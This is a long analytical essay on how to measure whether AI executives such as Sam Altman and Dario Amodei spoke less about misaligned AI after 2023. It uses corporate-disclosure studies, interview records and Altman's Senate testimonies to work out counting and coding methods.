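Mentions of "risk" on OpenAI's website rose from 45 in 2022 to 386 in 2024. Studies of other companies' disclosures show why this increase doesn't prove that OpenAI was writing far more about dangerous AI, including AI that escapes control.

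Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2025), in *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?*, searched more than 30,000 annual filings by public companies in the United States. The share of companies mentioning AI as a risk rose from 4 per cent for 2020 to 43 per cent for 2024. The researchers then read 444 sentences from 50 of the 2024 filings, including those of Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft. Most of these sentences were about legal trouble or competition. The researchers classified wider harms with a standard list that includes AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human values, and they recorded no company under that heading.

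British companies followed a similar course. Jaworski and Sutton (2026), in *The AI Risk Observatory*, had a language model classify passages from 9,821 annual reports. Between 2020 and 2025 the share of reports mentioning an AI risk rose from 2.8 to 41.2 per cent. Only 4.3 per cent of the 2025 reports had disclosures that they rated as substantive, meaning that the company described a specific mechanism and concrete measures. None of their ten categories of risk is misalignment. To check the categories, they let a model invent its own labels for about a hundred mentions, and no theme fell outside the ten. (A remark about a misaligned system could still be hidden under "operational/technical", which includes safety failures.)

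*Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct figures. It examined public documents, collected in early 2026, from 200 of the world's largest listed companies to see which of 24 AI risks they acknowledged. Of the 100 largest companies, 35 acknowledged that people might use AI for weapons or cyberattacks, and 2 acknowledged misalignment. Both of those 2 were among the 13 companies in the top 100 that develop general-purpose AI, 11 of which acknowledged discrimination by AI systems.

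These figures can't show whether AI executives talked less about misaligned AI after 2023. The sample excludes OpenAI and Anthropic because their shares were not publicly traded, and a single snapshot can't show a trend. Annual filings are also written for investors, so companies focus on threats to their own business and have legal reasons to be careful. But the studies show that risk language can grow more than tenfold while hardly anyone mentions misalignment, so counting "risk" or "safety" is not a reliable way to measure talk of misalignment.

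### How to build the missing count

To test whether AI executives talked less about misaligned AI after 2023, a word count needs a fixed list of speakers, a record of all their public appearances and a consistent way to calculate the rate of mentions.

The list of speakers should include everyone who was an AI executive at any time from 2019 to 2023, and the study should follow them to the end even if they change jobs. Pérez-Urbina chose people by the positions they held in March 2025. Doing the same in a study of change would leave out people such as Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati, who had left OpenAI by then. If the list were instead updated every year and the people who worry most left, talk of misalignment could decline even if no individual changed what they said (a composition effect). Later arrivals, such as Meta's Alexandr Wang, belong in a separate table.

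The sampling frame should cover executives' interviews, podcasts, speeches, testimony, essays and long posts. Researchers should search by the speaker's name, not by subject, because a search for "Altman AI risk" will miss interviews where risk didn't come up. Saeri and colleagues offer a good model. They ran the same search on every company's website, kept up to 80 results for each, used an AI agent to look for more, and then asked the companies to correct the list. Only 16 companies replied, but an executive's press office might find it easier to check a list of speeches.

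Two separate searches also make it possible to estimate how many appearances are still missing:

estimated total = (found by search A × found by search B) / found by both

If search A finds 60 of an executive's appearances in a year, search B finds 50, and 40 are on both lists, the estimated total is 60 × 50 / 40 = 75. Together the searches found 70 different appearances, so about five are missing. The formula assumes that being on one list doesn't make an appearance more likely to be on the other. Famous interviews tend to be on both, so the real number missing is probably higher. A separate estimate for each year is useful because more of the early appearances are likely to be lost.

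A count of executives' statements should include each appearance only once. Jaworski and Sutton had 1,561 documents from 884 companies for 2025, partly because companies file the same report in several formats. Counting documents instead of companies hardly changed their results (41.2 per cent of documents mentioned an AI risk, against 41.6 per cent of companies). Duplicates could distort a count of executives' statements much more, because people will clip and repost an alarming answer more than a dull interview.

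**Rates.** For each speaker and year, the study should record the number of appearances, the number of words the executive spoke or wrote, and the number of misalignment statements under the narrow definition. Both denominators are useful because they can disagree. Here is an invented case:

| | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Appearances | 20 | 20 |
| Words per appearance | 5,000 | 15,000 |
| Misalignment statements | 10 | 15 |
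| Appearances with at least one | 10 | 12 |
| Share of appearances | 50% | 60% |
| Statements per 10,000 words | 1.0 | 0.5 |

This executive raised the danger in a larger share of appearances but devoted a smaller part of each appearance to it. A study that published only one of these two rates could report a rise or a fall, depending on which it chose.

The group's figure should be the unweighted average of the executives' individual rates, so that whoever gives the most interviews doesn't dominate it. Spoken remarks and written essays need separate columns, and company articles should be excluded.

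If there are too many appearances to code, a researcher can code a large random sample from each year. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall from 40 to 20 per cent of appearances at the 5 per cent significance level, the researcher needs about 80 appearances from each year. Detecting a fall from 30 to 20 per cent takes about 290 from each year. Few executives will have made that many appearances in 2019, so for the early years it makes more sense to code every surviving appearance. A complete record describes what an executive said that year without sampling error, but a small number of appearances is still weak evidence of a lasting change in habits.

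The researchers should publish the coded passages, as Jaworski and Sutton did with their 24,189 mentions of AI, so that others can apply a broader definition or dispute a code. They should also publish the full list of appearances.

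## Allowing for interview questions and formats

Even a complete record of an executive's appearances depends on what other people asked. If interviewers ask about misaligned AI less often, the executive's rate of warnings will fall, even if the executive would have answered the question as before.

### How questions change the rate

For one speaker in one year,

rate = P(asked) × P(affirms if asked) + P(not asked) × P(volunteers)

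P(asked) is the share of interviews in which the interviewer brings up the danger first. P(affirms if asked) is the share of those interviews in which the speaker asserts or acknowledges it. P(volunteers) is the share of the remaining interviews in which the speaker raises it.

Take an invented executive who affirms the danger in 70 per cent of the interviews where someone asks about it and volunteers it in 10 per cent of the others. Interviewers ask in 60 per cent of interviews in the first year, but in only 20 per cent in a later year:

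- First year: 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.46
- Later year: 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.22

The rate falls from 46 to 22 per cent with no change in the speaker.

A researcher can remove this effect by recalculating both years with the same share of questions. At 40 per cent, halfway between the two years' shares, the rate is 34 per cent in both years. If the executive also becomes less willing to affirm the danger, and affirms it in only 50 per cent of the later interviews where someone asks, the raw rate falls to 18 per cent, 28 points below the first year. With the share held at 40 per cent, the rate falls from 34 to 26 per cent. So 8 of the 28 points come from the change in the executive's answers, and the other 20 from interviewers asking less often.

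In practice, it is hard to separate what executives choose to talk about from what they are asked, because they influence the questions. They choose which invitations to accept, and interviewers are more likely to ask about misaligned AI if the guest is known for warning about it. An executive who switched from sceptical journalists to friendly hosts would face fewer questions about it, and a rate adjusted for the questions asked would hide the effect of that choice, so a study should publish both the adjusted and unadjusted rates.

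The adjusted rate is also based on few answers. If interviewers ask about the danger in 8 of an executive's 40 interviews and the executive affirms it in 6 of those 8, the 95 per cent confidence interval for P(affirms if asked) runs from about 41 to 93 per cent.

### Amodei's answers about p(doom)

Dario Amodei's answers about p(doom) look like a decline if the series stops in 2024.

| Date | What the interviewer asked | What Amodei answered |
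|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | his chance of doom | 10 to 25 per cent, from several causes |
| November 2024 | "What's your p(doom) these days?" | no number |
| September 2025 | his p(doom) number | 25 per cent that things go "really, really badly" |
| June 2026 | whether Anthropic could cause the collapse he gives 10 to 25 per cent | accepts the figure and explains it |

In the answer that Lovely quotes, Amodei introduced the 2023 figure with "I think I've often said", so it wasn't new. The answer probably comes from The Logan Bartlett Show's *Dario Amodei's (CEO, Anthropic) AI Predictions Through 2030* (2023), a 6 October episode with a chapter called "Probability of AI Catastrophe".

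The November 2024 exchange probably took place at Cerebral Valley, a San Francisco conference run by the journalist Eric Newcomer. Newcomer's *Listen to Anthropic's Dario Amodei from Cerebral Valley* is a 28-minute recording of their conversation on stage. Hays (2024), in *The CEO of Anthropic blasts VC Marc Andreessen's argument*, reported that Amodei said there that current models were not smart or autonomous enough to pose much serious risk. But he also said that people laugh when chatbots do something unpredictable, and that developers would have to do "a better job of controlling the agents than that". If the exchange did take place there, he declined to give a number and warned about control within the same half-hour, and a study limited to p(doom) answers would miss the warning.

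Ten months later, Amodei was on stage again at a summit in Washington. According to Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025), he said "I really hate that term" but still gave a number, adding that there was a 75 per cent chance of things going really well. In Bloomberg's *Inside Anthropic, the $965 Billion AI Juggernaut* (June 2026), the interviewer, Emily Chang, supplied the number, telling Amodei that he had put the chance of "civilizational collapse" at roughly 10 to 25 per cent. He replied that "that probability" came from the technology existing in a world of many countries and companies, and that Anthropic could reduce the risk but never to zero.

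These answers don't show a decline in Amodei's stated probability of catastrophe. The 2025 figure is at the top of his 2023 range, and in 2026 he accepted the whole range again. The answers don't show a rise either, since "really, really badly" could include outcomes much milder than the civilisational catastrophe he described in 2023.

The clearest change is in manner. He objected to the term in both 2024 and 2025, once while refusing to give a number and once while giving one. In his January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei complains that some of the "least sensible voices" rose to the top when worry about AI peaked in 2023–2024. He thought their language was off-putting and reminiscent of religion or science fiction, but an executive can drop that language and still warn about AI.

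The November 2024 answer was softer in content too, because Amodei turned from the danger to AI's economic benefits and argued against slowing down. But his later answers didn't keep getting softer. In September 2026 he said "We need to slow down", quoted in CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026). Both remarks are about policy, though, and in neither does he say how large the danger is.

His p(doom) answers are weak evidence about misaligned AI in particular. In 2023 he named the model itself as one of the causes, but in 2025, according to Axios, he named no cause. So even a count that included answers with mixed causes would record a misalignment warning in 2023 and none in 2025, although his probability estimate had not fallen.

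Journalists' paraphrases can also change what an estimate appears to mean. In June 2025 Axios defined p(doom) as the probability that superintelligent AI destroys humanity and put Amodei's at 10 to 25 per cent, although his estimate covered harm from several causes, not just AI itself. Accounts of the question he was asked in September 2025 also differ. The Axios article says it was about his p(doom) number, but in an Axios post reproduced in TechRadar's *Anthropic's CEO gives 'a 25% chance things go really, really badly'*, the interviewer asks for the probability that AI "ends in disaster". A coder would need the recording to know what he was asked.

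### Altman's two interviews of December 2024

A lack of questions can't explain why Sam Altman sounded milder in December 2024. A Fox News interviewer asked him twice about AI taking charge, which gave him a clear opening to warn about misaligned AI, but he offered reassurance instead.

At the New York Times DealBook summit that month, Altman said that many of the safety concerns would arise only after AGI. He guessed that AGI would arrive sooner than most people expected and "matter much less", with the economy speeding up but the world going on mostly as before. Altman did talk about safety, but Lovely's extract doesn't include the question, so it is unclear who raised the subject.

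The wording of a question can still affect the answer. The first Fox question combined sentience, autonomous decisions and loss of human control, so Altman could choose which part to address. He said that consciousness wouldn't be the right question, and that the complexity of the tasks AI could do on its own would matter. In January 2023, someone had asked him for his best and worst cases, which invites an alarming answer from anyone. The difference in wording may explain some of the difference between "lights out for all of us" and his December answers. But the follow-up on Fox was only about AI becoming smarter than people or taking over, and he played that down too.

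Two interviews are not enough to measure a habit. If Altman still affirmed the danger 70 per cent of the time when someone asked, he would fail to do so twice in a row with a probability of 0.3 × 0.3, or 9 per cent. If the DealBook remark counts as acknowledging a danger that comes later, the result is one affirmation out of two, and the chance of one or none is 51 per cent. Both figures assume that the answers are independent, which is doubtful for two interviews in the same month. They are good evidence that what he said that month was softer, and weaker evidence that his answers had changed in general. (The senators' questions at his two hearings offer a closer comparison.)

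### Who sets the agenda

Executives or their companies usually choose the topics in speeches, essays and company films, while hosts mostly choose them in news interviews and podcasts. Executives may have moved between these formats since 2023, but nobody seems to have published a count of how much.

*The making of Anthropic*, a page in a database of executives' interviews, covers Amodei's appearances in autumn 2026, when Anthropic was listing its shares on Nasdaq. They include a company film, a video for investors, a livestreamed talk with the head of JPMorgan Chase, television interviews, a meeting of the UN Security Council and a White House event. The appearances for investors were probably new for him, but one season is too short to establish a trend.

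Formats without an interviewer can still contain warnings. In his remarks at a stock-market debut at Nasdaq, Amodei volunteered a promise to take as long as necessary to be confident that Anthropic's systems would "remain under human control". *The Adolescence of Technology* was also volunteered, and Axios described it as a 38-page warning of "real danger" to civilisation. But Amodei told Bloomberg that about five of its pages explain the difference between tasks and jobs, so counting all its words as misalignment talk would overstate the amount.

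Hosts can make a large difference within days. On 25 September 2023 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, whose co-founder Marc Andreessen dismisses fears about AI, posted Amodei and Midha (2023), in *Improving AI*. The chapter headings cover early language models, the gains from making models larger, physicists in AI, a training method and Anthropic's plans. None mentions risk. Eleven days later, the headings for the Bartlett episode included "Will AI destroy humanity?" and "Misuse of AI". Bartlett is an investor as well, so this isn't simply a contrast between investors and journalists. (Headings are only a rough guide. The training method in the first conversation, Constitutional AI, teaches a model to follow written principles, so alignment may well have come up.)

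Comparing interviews by the same host doesn't control for changes in the questions. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO)* from 2023 has three consecutive chapters on alignment, including "Misuse vs misalignment", which take up about 22 minutes of a two-hour interview. When Dwarkesh Patel interviewed Amodei again about three years later, the episode page's headings covered technical progress, computing power, profits, regulation and China, but not alignment. Although the host and guest are the same and the format is similar, a fall in misalignment talk between the two interviews could come entirely from Patel's choice of topics.

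Amodei was still discussing the subject with other hosts. The Interesting Times with Ross Douthat episode *Anthropic's Chief on A.I.: 'We Don't Know if the Models Are Conscious'* has a nearly six-minute chapter called "What if it goes rogue?". Another chapter, on white-collar "bloodbaths", suggests that the conversation took place after his 2025 warnings about jobs.

Staged events are easier to compare because organisers repeat the format. Amodei appeared at a Fortune conference in July 2023, which Oreskovic (2023) reported under the headline *A.I. could become too independent for us to control*. With Cerebral Valley in 2024 and the Axios summit in 2025, that gives one stage appearance a year for three years. Control came up in the first two, while the Axios report quotes a probability without giving a cause. But the hosts differed, and some events add questions from the audience. At a Council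 on Foreign Relations event, the host planned to ask his own questions for about half an hour before taking others from around 150 people in the hall and 350 online.

### What length and editing do to a count

A longer interview gives a speaker more chances to mention misaligned AI. Suppose an executive raises it at random, on average once per hour. The chance of at least one mention in t hours is 1 − e^(−t), which is about 15 per cent for a ten-minute interview and 86 per cent for a two-hour one. If the executive moved from short television interviews to long podcasts, the share of appearances that mention misaligned AI would therefore rise, even if the rate per word stayed the same.

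The rate per word can also mislead. If every host asks one question about the danger and the executive always gives the same short answer, the rate per appearance doesn't depend on the interview's length, but the rate per word is twelve times lower in a two-hour interview than in a ten-minute one. Real interviews probably combine both patterns.

Hosts also seem to save the question for the end. The chapter on catastrophe in the Bartlett episode starts 98 minutes into a 109-minute recording. Chang brings up the 10 to 25 per cent figure 45 minutes into Bloomberg's 47-minute film. A short interview might end before the question comes up, and a researcher who sampled only the first half-hour would miss both passages.

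The film also shows how much editing can change the word count used as the denominator. A week after the film, Bloomberg released a longer, 70-minute version of its interview with Amodei, *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026). His answer about leaving OpenAI takes up about 280 words there but about 120 in Bloomberg's transcript of the film. The exchange about collapse is in both versions. The longer version is the one to count, because editors may cut other answers more than the warnings, which would raise the rate of warnings per word in the edited version.

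Copies can also be misdated. The same database lists Moconomy's *Inside Anthropic* (2026), a re-upload of the Bloomberg film, under 11 November 2024. Anyone who trusted that date would conclude that Amodei accepted a 10 to 25 per cent chance of collapse in the same month that he declined to give a number.

Clips on social media are even shorter. The text of Axios' post about the 2025 summit includes the 25 per cent but not the 75 per cent or the complaint about the term. Amodei told Chang that people kept circulating three-second clips of his warnings about jobs without the remedies he had proposed. Different clips of Sundar Pichai's answer on the Lex Fridman podcast in 2025 could give opposite impressions. Axios quoted him as saying he was "optimistic on the p(doom) scenarios" but thought the underlying risk was "actually pretty high". An executive's own posts belong in a separate group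 from clips because they are mostly unprompted and can be so numerous that, if each counted as an appearance, they would far outnumber the interviews.

### Podcast transcripts as a source

Long podcasts are a good source because many have full transcripts and include the dull parts of a conversation. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast from April 2018 to March 2026, which include several years before ChatGPT and have the same host throughout.

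They had language models extract what each guest concluded about AI's risks and the reasoning behind it. Two models worked separately and a third combined their results. Of the 1,943 conclusions, 209 concerned existential risk, of which 106 were pessimistic, 87 optimistic and 16 neutral. Loss of control dominated the pessimistic arguments. Two people checked 200 of the extracted chains of reasoning and had no reservations about 196, though checking what the models extracted is a weaker test of what they missed.

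These totals can't show a decline among AI executives. Most guests on such a show are not AI executives, and the guests change from year to year, so a change in the yearly average could reflect who appeared rather than a change in anyone's views. Koçak and colleagues studied why people disagree and don't report pessimism by year. They also had the models work from summaries of each guest's statements, which may not show whether Fridman had asked about the subject.

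The transcripts would be more useful. Lex Fridman Podcast's *Dario Amodei* (2024) has an official transcript and came out on 11 November 2024, close to the time Amodei declined to give a p(doom). A coder could use the transcript to check whether that refusal was typical of how he talked about the danger that month.

Machine transcripts need checking against the audio, as the World Economic Forum warns readers of its podcast transcripts. One transcript of the Bloomberg film has Amodei saying that the software industry "gets not smaller", while another has "gets larger, not smaller". A missing word could reverse the meaning of a remark about whether people will keep control.

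### Coding the question

A study should record the exact question with each answer, along with whether the interviewer named the danger, what kind of danger it was and who supplied any number. A question can also assume the danger without asking about it. In the longer Bloomberg interview, Chang asked how people could trust rival AI companies to "cooperate on existential risk", and Amodei discussed which competitors he trusted. His answer shouldn't count as a failure to affirm the danger, because she hadn't asked whether it was real.

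Ready-made lists of questions can't replace the interview itself. The database entry for that interview lists 12 questions but omits this one and the one about collapse. Its summary also attributes the 10 to 25 per cent estimate to Amodei, although Chang brings up the figure in the film.

The next step is to calculate the rate separately for each format. Here is an invented case:

| Appearances with a warning | 2023 | 2025 |
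|---|---|---|
| Long podcasts | 12 of 20 (60%) | 6 of 10 (60%) |
| Short news interviews | 2 of 10 (20%) | 6 of 30 (20%) |
| All | 14 of 30 (47%) | 12 of 40 (30%) |

The overall rate falls by more than a third only because the executive gave more short interviews. But dividing the data by both format and question leaves very few appearances in each group. Forty appearances spread over five formats, with and without the question, average four per group. Using two or three broad formats and pooling several years is more practical.

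A study should calculate a separate rate for volunteered warnings, using only interviews in which nobody else raised the danger first. Including other interviews would make an executive seem less forthcoming in years when every interviewer opened with the subject. The study should list speeches and essays separately, since nobody is asking the executive questions. If the rate of volunteered warnings declines within a single format, interviewers' loss of interest is a much less likely explanation.

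## Comparing one speaker in similar settings: Altman's two Senate testimonies

Sam Altman testified before the US Senate on 16 May 2023 and again on 8 May 2025. Each time he submitted a written statement and then answered senators' questions in person. The two testimonies therefore suit a matched comparison of one speaker in similar settings at two dates. They also separate volunteered from prompted talk fairly clearly, because Altman chose what to include in the written statements and the senators chose most of the topics that followed.

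The reasoning behind the method fits on one line:

observed change = change in the speaker + change in the setting + chance

Altman gave both testimonies, so a difference between them can't come from a change in who is speaking (a composition effect). Comparing two Senate hearings also reduces the effect of the setting, though it can't remove it. A researcher should choose the pair by setting and date before looking for warnings in it. Altman has given so many interviews that someone who read them first could probably find one pair in which warnings declined and another in which they increased.

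### Counting words in the written statements

Altman's written testimony was about 4,460 words long for the first hearing (*Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, Altman, 2023) and about 1,340 for the second (*Testimony of Sam Altman*, Altman, 2025). Because the second is shorter, raw counts would exaggerate any fall, so the table also gives rates per 1,000 words.

| Terms | 2023 count | 2023 rate | 2025 count | 2025 rate |
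|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, safer, safely, safety, unsafe | 40 | 9.0 | 1 | 0.7 |
| Risk, risks | 10 | 2.2 | 1 | 0.7 |
| Regulation or licensing of AI | 8 | 1.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Extinction, misalignment, superintelligence, losing control of AI | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The counts cover the running text, without headings or endnotes. Including headings would add four safety words to the 2023 total. The counts also exclude "licensed content", which describes training data. One of the 40 safety words is "Safer", the name of a product that detects images of child abuse.

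The bottom row is the most relevant to the claim about misaligned AI. The rate at which Altman discussed misalignment in his written testimony was already zero in May 2023, at the height of that spring's warnings, so it could not fall.

A keyword search for "alignment" would show a decline, because the word appears twice in the 2023 statement and never in the 2025 one, but neither use is about misaligned AI. In one, Altman praises Microsoft's "unique alignment with our values", and the other is in the name of the Alignment Research Center, an outside group that tested GPT-4.

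Altman's mention of that test is the closest he came to the subject in writing. He told the senators that the Center had evaluated GPT-4's ability to carry out "certain autonomous actions", but he didn't say which actions or what danger they might pose. A reader who knew the field would think of an AI system escaping its developer's control.

Elsewhere he wrote that OpenAI couldn't anticipate every abuse or failure, largely because its systems were "still human-directed". His point was that users do unexpected things, though "still" suggests that the systems might not always be directed by humans. He also said that OpenAI was developing ways to assess models for capabilities that could destabilise public safety and national security, but he didn't say whether people or the models themselves would cause the instability.

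Altman supported his promise of growing caution with an endnote citing *Planning for AGI and Beyond*, the February 2023 post in which he wrote that OpenAI would proceed as if the risks were existential. A senator who read only the statement would have missed this stronger warning. A coder shouldn't add it to the statement's total, since that would count the February post twice.

Altman went into clearly less detail about safety in his 2025 statement than in his 2023 one. In 2023 he gave separate sections to privacy, children, accuracy, disinformation and cybersecurity, and described more than six months of work on GPT-4 before its release. He also told the senators to expect AI to displace some jobs. In 2025 he covered safety in a few sentences, saying that AGI had to be safe to reach its potential, that its capabilities would create "new risk areas", and that OpenAI tested its models relentlessly.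 He didn't mention job losses or repeat his 2023 proposal that the government consider licensing or registering the most capable models.

The 2025 statement is so short that some of the drops in the table are not good evidence on their own. If the eight regulation and licensing words had fallen at random among the 5,800 words of the two statements, the chance of all eight landing in the longer one would be (4,460 / 5,800)⁸, or about 12 per cent. The same reasoning gives about 24 per cent for a split in the risk words at least as lopsided as the real one, and less than 1 in 3,000 for the safety words. All three figures are too low, because words on one subject cluster together. The case that Altman stopped asking for licences therefore rests mainly on reading the statements. It is a good case because he made a specific proposal in the earlier statement and left it out of the later one.

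A keyword search would miss the change in Altman's reassurances. In 2023 he wrote that the benefits of the tools OpenAI had already deployed "vastly outweigh the risks". In 2025 he wrote that the good would outweigh the bad "by orders of magnitude", but he was now referring to AGI, which didn't yet exist and which he expected within President Trump's term. A coder would record the 2025 statement as minimising a danger without naming its cause. The change is the best evidence in the written statements that his tone had softened, but it isn't specifically about misalignment.

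### What Altman told the senators in 2023

Altman came closer to discussing misaligned AI in his spoken answers, partly because the senators also came closer to it. The Senate Judiciary Committee's official transcript, *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), shows that early in the hearing the chair, Richard Blumenthal, read out the line from Altman's 2015 blog post about the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. He then suggested that Altman "may have had in mind the effect on jobs", which Blumenthal called his own biggest nightmare, and asked what Altman's was.

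The 2015 post was about machines wiping people out, but Altman didn't correct him and talked about jobs instead. He also said that people should think of GPT-4 as "a tool, not a creature" and that they had a great deal of control over how they used it.

Another witness, Gary Marcus, brought the conversation back to Altman's worst fear. Marcus told the senators that he didn't think it was employment, and that Altman had never said what it was. When Blumenthal invited a reply, Altman said he feared that the industry would "cause significant harm to the world", and that this could happen in many different ways. He then made the much-quoted remark that if the technology goes wrong, "it can go quite wrong".

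A coder would record this as a prompted assertion of serious harm with no cause named. Altman had just heard his own extinction warning read aloud, and a fellow witness had pressed him to say what he feared, but he mentioned neither extinction nor loss of control. Two weeks later he signed the extinction statement, so his vagueness at the hearing is poor evidence of what he was willing to say elsewhere that month.

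Altman's plainest reference to misaligned AI came in an answer about regulation. Senator John Kennedy asked the witnesses to assume that a "berserk wing" of the AI community might use the technology to kill everyone, on purpose or by accident, and to name the reforms they would want. Altman proposed a licensing agency, safety standards and independent audits. He said the standards should test, for example, whether a model can "self-replicate and self-exfiltrate into the wild", meaning copy itself and escape. Kennedy had described people misusing AI, but Altman's example was a danger from the model itself. His answer just about meets the narrow definition, although a second coder might object that he was describing a test.

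He also made a remark that is harder to classify. Senator Josh Hawley asked whether he would pause development for six months, as the open letter of March 2023 had proposed. Altman said OpenAI saw nothing to make it fear that merely training its next model would create "something dangerous", and then added, "But that may happen." It is difficult to blame users for a danger that arises in training, before anyone uses the model, but Altman named no cause, so a strict coder would enter "none".

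Near the end, Blumenthal asked whether transparency, accountability and limits on use were a good starting point. Altman agreed, and added that the hearing had mostly covered current risks and that people should also discuss how to confront the challenges of more capable systems, which were "maybe not super far" away. Blumenthal hadn't asked about future systems, but Marcus had brought up long-term risk a few minutes earlier and Altman credited him, so the warning wasn't clearly unprompted.

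### The singularity question in 2025

Altman's spoken openings differed as much as his written statements. In 2023 he told the senators that AI created serious risks and that he shared people's anxiety about how it could change their lives. In 2025 he set his script aside and told a story about learning to program in an attic in St. Louis, without mentioning any risks.

After that, the senators gave Altman few chances to discuss misaligned AI. Tim Sheehy of Montana joked about "Terminator and Skynet", said he slept better knowing that the witnesses were in charge, and asked what they needed from the government to win the AI race. Only John Fetterman of Pennsylvania seriously raised anything close to the subject. He told Altman that some people were worried about AI and asked him to address the singularity, the point at which AI improves itself so fast that nobody can predict what follows.

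According to Lima-Strong's *Transcript: Sam Altman Testifies At US Senate Hearing On AI Competitiveness* (2025), Altman replied that he was "incredibly excited about the rate of progress" but also cautious, and that he felt small next to it. He expected tools "that we can't quite wrap our heads around", which would start helping people build the tools that follow. He thought this could go wonderfully if people approached it "with humility and some caution".

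Altman described AI that helps build better AI, a standard part of loss-of-control scenarios, without saying that anything might go wrong. The word "caution" implies some danger, so the stance barely qualifies as "acknowledges".

| Who raised the subject | What Altman answered | Stance | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blumenthal, 2023: the 2015 warning, as a fear about jobs | jobs will change, and GPT-4 is a tool | minimises | none |
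| Marcus, 2023: Altman's unstated worst fear | the industry could seriously harm the world | asserts | none |
| Kennedy, 2023: people using AI to kill everyone | test whether models can copy themselves and escape | acknowledges | misalignment |
| Hawley, 2023: a six-month pause | training might one day create something dangerous | acknowledges | none, or misalignment |
| Fetterman, 2025: the singularity | exciting, and a reason for some caution | acknowledges | none |

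On a strict reading, Altman talked about misalignment once in 2023 and not at all in 2025. This is very weak evidence of decline, because he had four prompts in 2023 and only one in 2025. If he brings up misalignment in response to one such prompt in four, he will not mention it in response to a single prompt 75% of the time. Fetterman's question was also vaguer than Kennedy's, which mentioned everyone dying.

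Altman discussed other dangers in 2025. He told one senator that people's growing reliance on AI for emotional support needed careful watching, and another that privacy would become one of the most important issues with AI. His position had plainly changed on regulation. When the chair, Ted Cruz, asked about a "heavy-handed prior approval" regime like Europe's, Altman called it "disastrous", which reporters contrasted with his 2023 call for licensing. Senator Brian Schatz then asked whether self-regulation was enough. Altman said no, but added, referring to policy, that having learned more about how the world works, he was "more afraid that it could go too far".

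### The written answers of June 2023

Altman also answered follow-up questions on 22 June 2023, about three weeks after he signed the extinction statement. In *Questions for the Record*, Altman (2023) again supported licensing for future, more capable models and compared it with licensing in air travel, power generation, drug manufacturing and banking. He didn't mention extinction or losing control of AI.

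Altman had little reason to discuss misaligned AI in most of his answers, since the senators had asked about copyright, children and legal liability. At the hearing, however, he had promised Kennedy a longer list of dangerous capabilities to test for, and Kennedy now asked for it in writing. Altman enclosed the GPT-4 System Card, OpenAI's report on that model's risks, and told Kennedy which pages to read. His answer does not include the example he had given aloud of a model that copies itself and escapes.

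The card Altman sent the Senate complicates a count because it touches on the subject. His May statement had cited page 15 of the same card for the test of GPT-4's autonomous actions. Because the card is a company document, it belongs in the separate count of company texts.

On liability, Altman came close to arguing the opposite of a misalignment warning. He wrote that an AI system's output depends partly on "human-driven commands", and that the law should consider whether a user had ignored the rules. This was a sensible point about the chatbots of 2023, and it places much of the responsibility for harm on people. A full comparison would also include the written answers the Commerce Committee requested by 29 May 2025.

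### Where the match fails

Both hearings put Altman in front of senators, but the senators had gathered for different purposes.

| | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Committee | Judiciary, subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law | Commerce, Science and Transportation |
| Title | *Oversight of A.I.: Rules for Artificial Intelligence* | *Winning the AI Race: Strengthening U.S. Capabilities in Computing and Innovation* |
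| Chair | Richard Blumenthal, Democrat | Ted Cruz, Republican |
| Other witnesses | Christina Montgomery of IBM, Gary Marcus | executives from Microsoft and the chip and computing firms AMD and CoreWeave |
| Altman's written statement | about 4,460 words | about 1,340 words |

The hearings' titles alone could explain much of the drop in talk of safety and licensing, because witnesses write to the topic they are given, which was rules at the first hearing and winning a race at the second. The chairs' opening remarks reinforced this difference. Blumenthal opened the first hearing with a recording of an AI imitation of his voice and a list of the harms AI could do. Cruz opened the second by criticising former President Biden for an executive order that "cast AI as dangerous and opaque".

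The choice of witnesses may have mattered even more for the spoken answers. In 2023, Altman said "quite wrong" only after Marcus, a critic of the industry, pointed out that he had dodged the question. In 2025, every witness came from a technology company, and nobody raised that objection after Altman answered Fetterman.

A short statement is more likely than a long one to omit a rarely mentioned subject by chance. If Altman wrote about misaligned AI on average once every 2,000 words, he would still omit it from about half of 1,340-word statements (e^(−0.67) ≈ 0.51), but from only about 11 per cent of 4,460-word statements. Its absence from his long 2023 statement is therefore more informative than its absence from his short 2025 one.

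A second witness could help to separate the speaker from the setting. Imagine somebody with settled views who wrote for both hearings and whose safety words fell from 6 to 2 per 1,000. The change of setting would then have cut the rate to a third. Applying the same cut to Altman's 9.0 gives an expected rate of 3.0, or about four safety words in his 2025 statement. He used one. Someone who averages four will use one or none about 9 per cent of the time, so a drop that looked overwhelming would become merely suggestive. (Economists call this approach difference-in-differences. It assumes that the setting affects both witnesses equally.)

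### A second test: Altman's essays

Comparing essays avoids the influence of senators and other witnesses. In *The Intelligence Age*, published in September 2024, the only specific risk Altman named was disruption to the labour market. The essay contains no misalignment talk under either definition, but whether this is evidence of a decline depends on which earlier essay it is compared with.

The fall from the 2015 post is very large, but the two are more than nine years apart. Altman was still writing about a clash between people and AI in *The Merge* in December 2017, so the change could have come at any time in the following seven years, much of which was before 2023.

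*Planning for AGI and Beyond* is a better comparison because it dates from February 2023. In it Altman treated the risks as existential, and 19 months later he wrote about jobs. That is a decline, at least under the broad definition, and a clearer one than anything in the written testimonies. But the two essays had different purposes. The earlier one explained how a company planned to handle AGI, which calls for some discussion of what could go wrong, while the later one was about the prosperity AI might bring.

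The essay and the 2025 statement also overlap. In the statement, Altman used the phrase "the Intelligence Age" for a time when everyone's lives can be better than anyone's life today. Speakers repeat a message once they have settled on it, so these two texts, less than eight months apart, are not fully independent evidence.

### From one speaker to a group

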